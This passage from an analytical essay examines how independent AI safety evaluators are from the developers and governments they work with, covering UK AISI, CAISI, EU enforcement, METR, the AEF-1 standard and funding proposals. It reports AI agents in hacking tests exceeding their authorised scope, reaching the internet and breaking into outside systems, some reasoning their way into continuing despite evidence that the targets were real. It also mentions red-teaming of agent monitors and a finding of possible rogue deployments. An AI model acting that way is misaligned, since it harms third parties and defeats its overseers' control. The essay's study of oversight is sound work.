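The institute published its report about a week after the alert. It told OpenAI about the findings on 3 August, and OpenAI's post of 4 August already linked to the report, so OpenAI had very little time to ask for changes. Both companies responded by stressing the unusual test conditions. Anthropic pointed out that the prompts had set no specific limits on internet use and that no agent had escaped from a secure environment, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026), but AISI had already made both points.

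AISI also had a conflict of interest, because it was investigating its own mistake. It called the agents' conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", but this description is generous, because AISI learned of the conduct from a security alert on its own network. An institute that exists to find dangers may also benefit from alarming results. However, AISI listed its errors in some detail and planned an outside review by METR.

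### Break-ins during the companies' own tests

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents had broken into outside systems during tests the companies were running themselves.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes hacking tests in which agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, looking for solutions to the test. An agent had first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and one OpenAI team saw signs of such access that month. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't understand how far the problem went, and the tests resumed.

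OpenAI discovered the agents' activity through an alert on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later, after Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI's first disclosure left a lot out. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI published the full technical report on 26 August.

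OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a mistake in setting up test environments built by the security company Irregular. Anthropic hadn't noticed the earliest case, which dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had detected anything.

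Anthropic's first explanation was fairly favorable to its product. The company thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It based this partly on the models' written reasoning, which often described the internet as a simulation.

In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) changed its view. Researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and reran the model from points midway through its attack. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on its behavior, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. It also disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else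 as severe.

Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself. But for at least a month, the public had only the company's first explanation, in which Anthropic blamed the test more than the model.

| Test | Earliest known activity | Discovery | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August |
| OpenAI's internal tests | May | Partly in late May, fully on 19–20 July | 21 July |
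| Anthropic's tests, first three cases | April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's tests, fourth case | January | August | After 31 August |

The companies published about as quickly as the government once they understood that something serious had happened, at least in the first three rows. AISI noticed sooner, in three days rather than weeks or months. That comparison is rough, because AISI had 122 runs to watch and Anthropic had more than 141,000. AISI was also still checking its older tests for similar behaviour when it published.

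### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's results are stronger evidence for separately designed tests. The model never went beyond its authorised target in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. But in its own simulation-based evaluation, published on 28 September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

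Both results may be correct. The tests used different environments, and a model can learn to respect the boundary in one kind of task without learning to respect it in another. But anyone who had read only OpenAI's figure would have thought the problem was solved. AISI's result shows that a second team, with its own idea of what to look for, can find a weakness that the developer's test missed, though it doesn't show that OpenAI chose a flattering test.

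### Tests that governments run together

In July 2025, nine members of the international network of government institutes tested agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking. Seah and colleagues reported the results in January 2026 in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. The United States didn't take part, and no developer had a leading role.

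The exercise still had serious scoring problems. Adan and colleagues report that the automatic scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on which model did the scoring. In most risk categories, the disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Errors this large could easily hide a shift of five percentage points caused by a developer's influence. Governments that keep developers out of a test therefore still have to check their own scoring before they can trust the result.

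Adan and colleagues used this exercise and two earlier ones to study who controls a government test. They separate *design authority*, the power to decide what a test measures and how, from *infrastructure authority*, control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs. An institute can have one without the other. Suppose a government institute writes every fraudulent email used to test the invoice agent, but the agent runs only on its maker's computers. The maker can't make the emails easier for the agent to handle, but it can end the test by closing the institute's account.

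The researchers coded 29 roles that ten institutes had played across the three exercises. In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in one. The researchers found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Singapore ran the ten tasks that Kenya wrote for the 2025 test of agents.

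Canada's position suggests that money isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also caution that published reports may leave out some of what participants did, and that an institute may have chosen a smaller role. Their evidence shows how governments divided the work, but not whether Kenya or Canada asked to run models and were refused.

The researchers applied the same scheme to twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and rated only two as having high independence. In both, the African team controlled the design and the infrastructure. The researchers gave a rating of partial independence to Uhura, a benchmark designed by the research community Masakhane. Masakhane tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, using free credits from OpenAI, and several of Uhura's co-authors worked for OpenAI.

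This pattern partly reflects how Adan and colleagues define independence, as they acknowledge. Their definition includes the ability to run and repeat a test, so a team without its own infrastructure can't score very high. The study also doesn't measure whether dependent teams got less accurate results. It is most useful as a reminder to ask who could stop a test as well as who wrote it.

### How independent UK AISI is

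UK AISI has a great deal of control over the design of its tests but much less over its access to models. For the July test, it chose the ranges, the prompts and the internet access, and decided when to publish. The first joint exercise used an open model, which an institute can download and keep, but an institute needs the developer's permission each time it tests a closed model, particularly before release.

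Developers can also attach conditions to that permission, and the break-ins gave them good reasons to do so. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without protections against hacking. AISI also tightened its rules, and its testers must now justify internet access.

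These are sensible precautions, but they could give developers a say in set-up decisions that AISI used to make alone. A model without internet access can't download tools, so it may look worse at hacking than it is. A developer that refuses internet access for safety reasons may therefore also get a more reassuring score, whether or not it wanted one. The institute could reduce this by installing the tools an attacker would download on the range, but it would have to guess which ones a capable agent would want.

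The US government can also interfere with British testing. On 25 September, Reuters reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Officials wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

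The request was consistent with Trump's June order, which seeks early access for the US government. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had then reversed its request. American developers could again give the British institute early access without displeasing the White House. Decisions made in Washington had therefore changed AISI's prospects of testing the most advanced models twice in under three weeks.

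The request might help explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute before the model's launch on 1 September, but this is uncertain because reports of the request appeared more than three weeks after the launch. British officials instead feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times.

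There is a reasonable case for letting the Americans test first. If a new model can find flaws in American power stations or banks, the US government has an obvious interest in fixing them before more people get the model. But developers often give testers only a few weeks before a launch, and a British test that has to wait for an American one may get only the last few days. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports. If it were the only government body to test a model before release, the public might learn nothing from a government source until after the launch.

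For these reasons, "independent" is too strong a word for UK AISI without qualification. Its published work gives good reason to think it reaches its own conclusions, but it can't decide for itself which unreleased models to test.

### CAISSI's budget and managers

CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, gives it more reason to accept tools, test cases and staff time from developers, as CAISI planned to do with Microsoft. A larger budget would make it less dependent on developers by letting it build more of its own tests, but it would still need their permission to use those tests on unreleased models.

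The centre also has no permanent director. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported in a story carried by ABC News that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that the arrangement could lead to altered or muted findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

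The president's attention might help a centre get models from reluctant companies, but it might also help a company get a report softened. An informal arrangement makes such softening harder to rule out, because if a White House official asks for a change by phone, there may be no document for Congress or a court to request later.

CAISI's work can still reach the public through a partner. In July, several weeks after officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its reports, AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model trailed the leading closed American models. The case doesn't show whether officials would have allowed AISI to publish a joint result that embarrassed an American company.

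### Staff who come from developers

The CAISI director dismissed in April 2026 had come from Anthropic. Officials may have objected to hiring from industry in general, to Anthropic in particular, or to something unrelated.

A testing institute has strong reasons to hire people who have worked for developers. Someone who has trained models knows how to get the best performance out of them, which internal records to ask for and when a company's technical excuse is weak. Few people learn these things outside the companies. In February 2024 the British institute announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and from Oxford University. Without such people, an institute could have to rely on the developer's own engineers to explain the test results, which would not make it more independent.

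Institute staff who used to work for a developer may keep old loyalties, company shares or the hope of going back. Laffont and Tirole's theory of capture includes the prospect of a later industry job, and Kwak's evidence suggests that officials listen more readily to people they see as part of their own group. A director who used to work at Anthropic might be too easy on Anthropic's models or too hard on OpenAI's, and OpenAI would have grounds to complain even if the director was fair.

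An institute can deal with some of these conflicts through ordinary rules. It can require new staff to sell their shares, keep them away from tests of their former employer and make them wait before they return to industry. Each rule has drawbacks. A director who used to work at Anthropic and must step aside whenever it submits a model will miss some of the most important tests, and a small institute will find it much harder than a large one to assign someone else. A long wait before returning to industry will put off good candidates.

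Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is to put nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such institutions. Political independence is separate from independence from industry, though. An official with no ties to any developer may still want favorable results for American models, and a former Anthropic engineer may be willing to report findings the White House won't like.

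### The European Union's legal powers

Unlike the American and British institutes, the European Commission doesn't have to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

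A developer that wants to sell in Europe therefore has much more to lose by refusing a test there than in Britain. An evaluator with these powers also has less reason to soften a report to get invited back. But an evaluator can have these powers and still lack the skill to write a good test. In the 2025 exercise on agents, the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests and helped analyse the results, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it contributing new tasks or metrics. That was a year before its new powers took effect, and the office may have gained expertise since.

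The Commission's first reported moves concerned the summer's break-ins. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. These steps concern how the companies run their own tests, not a Commission test of an agent, and they had not yet led to a fine.

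Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. The argument looks strongest for the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never intended to release, and weaker for models that the companies went on to sell. If the lawyers are right about both kinds of model, the Commission could examine a finished product but would have little power over earlier tests, even when an agent being tested breaks into someone else's computers.

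Enforcement could also make companies less open. Anthropic voluntarily searched for old break-ins and published what it found, and it may now face an investigation partly as a result. Another company might decide not to search its records. Hiding a break-in is also risky, because the victim may announce it first, as Hugging Face did. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything, so a company that kept quiet might well have gone undetected. The Commission could encourage searches by treating companies that report their own failures more leniently than those that conceal them.

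## Third-party auditors and who pays them

Developers can also bring in evaluators who work for neither the company nor a government. Illinois will require large developers to do this from 2028, but in 2026 outside evaluators worked almost entirely at developers' invitation. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced models and reviews developers' claims about their risks. It also states in its reports the terms it worked under, whereas NIST has not stated the terms of CAISI's agreements.

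### How METR works with developers

From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks. A developer could set the same terms for a test of an agent, although this assessment measured a company's pace.

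Some of METR's other projects have been much shorter. In March 2026 it reported that one employee had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents (METR, *Updates*). For a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one person for three weeks. These two exercises took three and six weeks of working time respectively, compared with roughly 27 for the eleven-week assessment. Even so, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

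Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic used that right and whether any findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

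Suppose METR tested the invoice agent on these terms and concluded that the risk of fraud was low, but the agent's maker redacted the success rate for malicious attachments. Customers would at least learn that a figure was missing and that the conclusion depended on it. That is better than a system card that leaves the attachments out, which could lead customers to think nobody had tested them. But customers would still have to trust METR's judgement of a number they couldn't see.

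Redaction rights have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. When Anthropic planned changes to its report, METR updated its review, but it published both versions of the review and recommended the original. If an evaluator keeps its first version public, a developer can't get a finding softened unnoticed.

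Access to Anthropic's private report also let METR compare it with the public one. The public report, released in August, described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed their early-warning threshold.

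Anthropic also narrowed the eleven-week assessment midway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, such as the work involved, but this is a documented case of a developer changing the scope of an outside assessment while it was under way. The public knows about the change because METR disclosed it.

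METR used different terms when it worked with several companies at once. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, which could approve the non-public evidence that METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's conclusion, which the four companies are unlikely to have asked for, was that agents inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

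### Tokens, donors and social ties

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, but it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't financially independent, because tokens are the main product AI developers sell and the ones METR received could be worth millions of dollars. The tokens are valuable, but METR can't spend them on salaries, so they would give a developer much influence only if METR couldn't afford to do its tests without them.

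METR probably could afford many of them. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is seven times CAISI's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years.

METR's donors may be a bigger problem than the tokens. Gyges traces part of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to the funder, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

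It's unclear which way such a donor would want a report to lean. An investor in Anthropic might prefer a mild verdict on its risks. But two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published its finding that the company was improving its models twice as fast. That finding could alarm a regulator and please a shareholder. Many people who donate to AI safety give because they think AI is dangerous, and that could push an evaluator towards finding danger.

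METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Kwak worries about the same situation in bank regulation. Gyges also doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees could keep track of a company with thousands.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar commitment that month, and attributes both commitments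 to public and political pressure. In the accord they signed with Trump at the end of the month, six companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Akinai's report in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), six METR staff received company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's eleven-week assessment came out three weeks later with most of the key evidence redacted. Anthropic could therefore remove much of the support for METR's conclusion, even though it couldn't stop METR from publishing it.

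Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. By Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria are reasonable, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how such embedded evaluators should work. It calls on developers to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that the idea of embedding evaluators borrows from resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Amodei instead compared it to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

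An evaluator who comes in every day can learn things that a visitor would miss. Someone working at OpenAI's offices, for example, might have noticed in time that UK AISI had a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. But resident nuclear inspectors work for a federal agency that can order a reactor to shut down, and the plant's owner doesn't choose them and can't send them away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can end its access. Gyges considers the comparison with bank supervisors so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. Gyges is right about the difference in power, but the accusation of bad faith goes further than the evidence, since Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator and not as a substitute for a regulator.

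Embedded evaluators also have to ask the public to trust them. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warned against relying on that trust in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore prefers that companies publish the evidence, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Six weeks later, METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most of the key evidence.

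### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

The AI Evaluator Forum has a 19-page standard for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. It includes a checklist that METR has used in its reports. Four of its provisions bear most directly on independence:

- **Control (section 2.2).** The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
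- **Ownership (section 2.4(3)).** The evaluator must disclose an equity stake held by one of the developer's competitors.
- **Employment (section 2.4(5)).** The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

After the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman questioned the independence of the Forum's members, people involved in the Forum pointed to the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard was full of loopholes.

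The employment question covers only current employment. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one member of the team had been discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still recorded "No". Bak-Coleman also cites a METR researcher who had worked at OpenAI and contributed to a report that covered it. The checklist did not show the researcher's earlier job. Scientific journals normally also ask about recent ties. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

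METR did more about the job offer than the checklist required. It disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report, said that the person had declined the offer, and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. METR's own policy also sets a broader test than AEF-1's employment question: whether full details of a conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". The example shows a weakness in the standard more than misconduct by METR, because a less scrupulous evaluator could have filled in the same checklist without taking these extra steps.

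Bak-Coleman objects that section 2.2 bars control of an assessor by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still assess OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart-medicine associations use a stricter rule for the experts who write their guidelines. Experts with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

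AEF-1 also has gaps on relatives and donors. It mentions shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant, but Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister, takes money from a charity whose founder has invested in the developer, and accepts a job offer during the evaluation. No specific question on the checklist would catch any of this, though the general duty to disclose conflicts might. Questions about the past four years and about siblings would take evaluators very little effort to answer. Questions about donors' investments would be harder, since a large foundation may hold shares in nearly every big technology company through ordinary funds. The Forum would probably need to set a minimum size for the investments that evaluators must report.

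The remaining objection is that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Disclosure can't remove this conflict, because every evaluator that depends on a developer's permission has it. METR acknowledged in its November report that criticising redactions could affect its future access. So far its criticism has not had that effect at Anthropic, which gave METR closer access five months after the harsh review in May. But METR is well known, and developers get publicity from working with it. A small evaluator that published a similar review might not be invited back.

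### Scale AI and Meta

An evaluator can also lose its independence after its appointment. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute named Scale AI the first outside company it had authorised to evaluate models. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, without voting rights, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The government kept working with Scale, including on the chemistry test that the company published in 2026.

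It is unclear how AEF-1 would apply to Scale. If Scale evaluated a Meta model, Meta could argue that its non-voting shares don't amount to control. If Scale evaluated a model from one of Meta's rivals, it would have to disclose Meta's stake but could continue, even though Meta owns almost half of the company.

There is no evidence that Scale has favoured Meta, and its ability to do so is limited because the government chose the subject of the chemistry test and analyses the results itself. Access may be the more immediate problem, because OpenAI or Google would have good reason to hesitate before giving an unreleased model to a company partly owned by a competitor. A government could prepare by requiring outside evaluators to report changes in ownership and by keeping the right to reassign the work.

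### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on a company's employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged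 open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to METR can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can also enforce a legitimate policy more strictly against people who annoy it. An outsider would need to see what the researchers sent to METR, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches to judge between the accounts.

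The dismissals could affect evaluations whichever account is right. An employee at another company who reads about them may give METR only short, approved answers. OpenAI doesn't seem to have stopped working with METR, since METR published its study of OpenAI's monitoring systems less than two weeks later. But the right to interview staff is much less useful to evaluators if the staff don't know what they may say. Developers could fix this by agreeing with the evaluator in advance, in writing, which topics employees may discuss freely and whom to ask about the rest.

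### Who should choose, pay and publish

Companies usually choose and pay their own assessors, an arrangement that has failed elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues point to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one could go to another. Agencies that wanted business therefore gave top ratings to securities full of risky mortgages.

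Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator, governed by neither the companies nor the evaluators, would choose and pay an "independent verification organisation" for each evaluation. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Independent selection and repeat tests make the plan closer to the Gujarat trial than a common fund alone would be.

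The evaluator would record its plan before testing and give reasons for later changes. If the maker of the invoice agent refused to hand over its records of attachment attacks, an arbitrator could order it to. If the maker still didn't provide them, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to judge the agent, so the maker would gain nothing by withholding them. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

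This plan addresses more of the conflicts than any of the other proposals, but it needs a law and several institutions that don't exist yet, and it would make the administrator the obvious target for lobbying. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests a simpler version, in which the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, would help start a pooled fund. That could happen much sooner, but developers would remain closely involved in the funding. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessment as something its members use "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with them.

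*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how much an audit can prove, and sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

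Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. The waiting period would close much of the employment gap in AEF-1. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper is less definite about who should pay auditors, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company. Some of its authors work for METR and other evaluators, which would probably get more work if governments adopted the plan. The same is true of some of the people behind the common fund.

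Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists responds to the NSA's double role under the executive order by using federally funded research centres. Private organisations run these centres with government funding under long-term contracts. The centres can handle classified work, which most AI evaluators can't, and a developer couldn't hire or dismiss them. But they would be less independent of the government, which might want good results for American models or prefer to keep bad results secret.

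The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators but lets developers appoint them. The code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. They must give evaluators adequate access and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission. UK AISI asked developers for a similar guarantee.

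The European Commission could get much stronger rights for its own evaluations under draft rules welcomed by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The rules would cover access to model weights, the computers that run the model, and everything a developer's own employees can see. Developers would have to give the Commission the employee-like access that Anthropic gave METR voluntarily.

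| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who publishes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Practice |
| Four assurance levels | Not settled, but companies couldn't shop around | Not settled | Auditor and company, in summary or redacted form | Proposal |
| Common fund | Fund administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | A public statement for each evaluation | Proposal |
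| Federally funded research centres | Government | Government | Probably the agency that ordered the work | Proposal |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Left open | Mainly the developer, in summary | Voluntary code linked to a law |

Kalkar and colleagues list the laws on outside evaluation that American states have begun to pass. In September 2026 California created an official designation for verification organisations, but no developer has to use one. Connecticut approved a pilot with up to five such organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. Virginia ordered a study. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department.

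Developers are trying to influence these laws too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic floated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Such a high threshold may be sensible for a power to block a model, but an agent that processed invoices and regularly paid fraudsters would probably never reach it, however independent its evaluator was.

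Illinois has gone furthest. Under a law passed in July 2026, large developers must have an outside audit for catastrophic risks every year starting in 2028, and the auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer. The law does not name a body to choose or approve auditors. If developers hire their own, Illinois will have to decide whether an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer's audit fees counts as financially independent.
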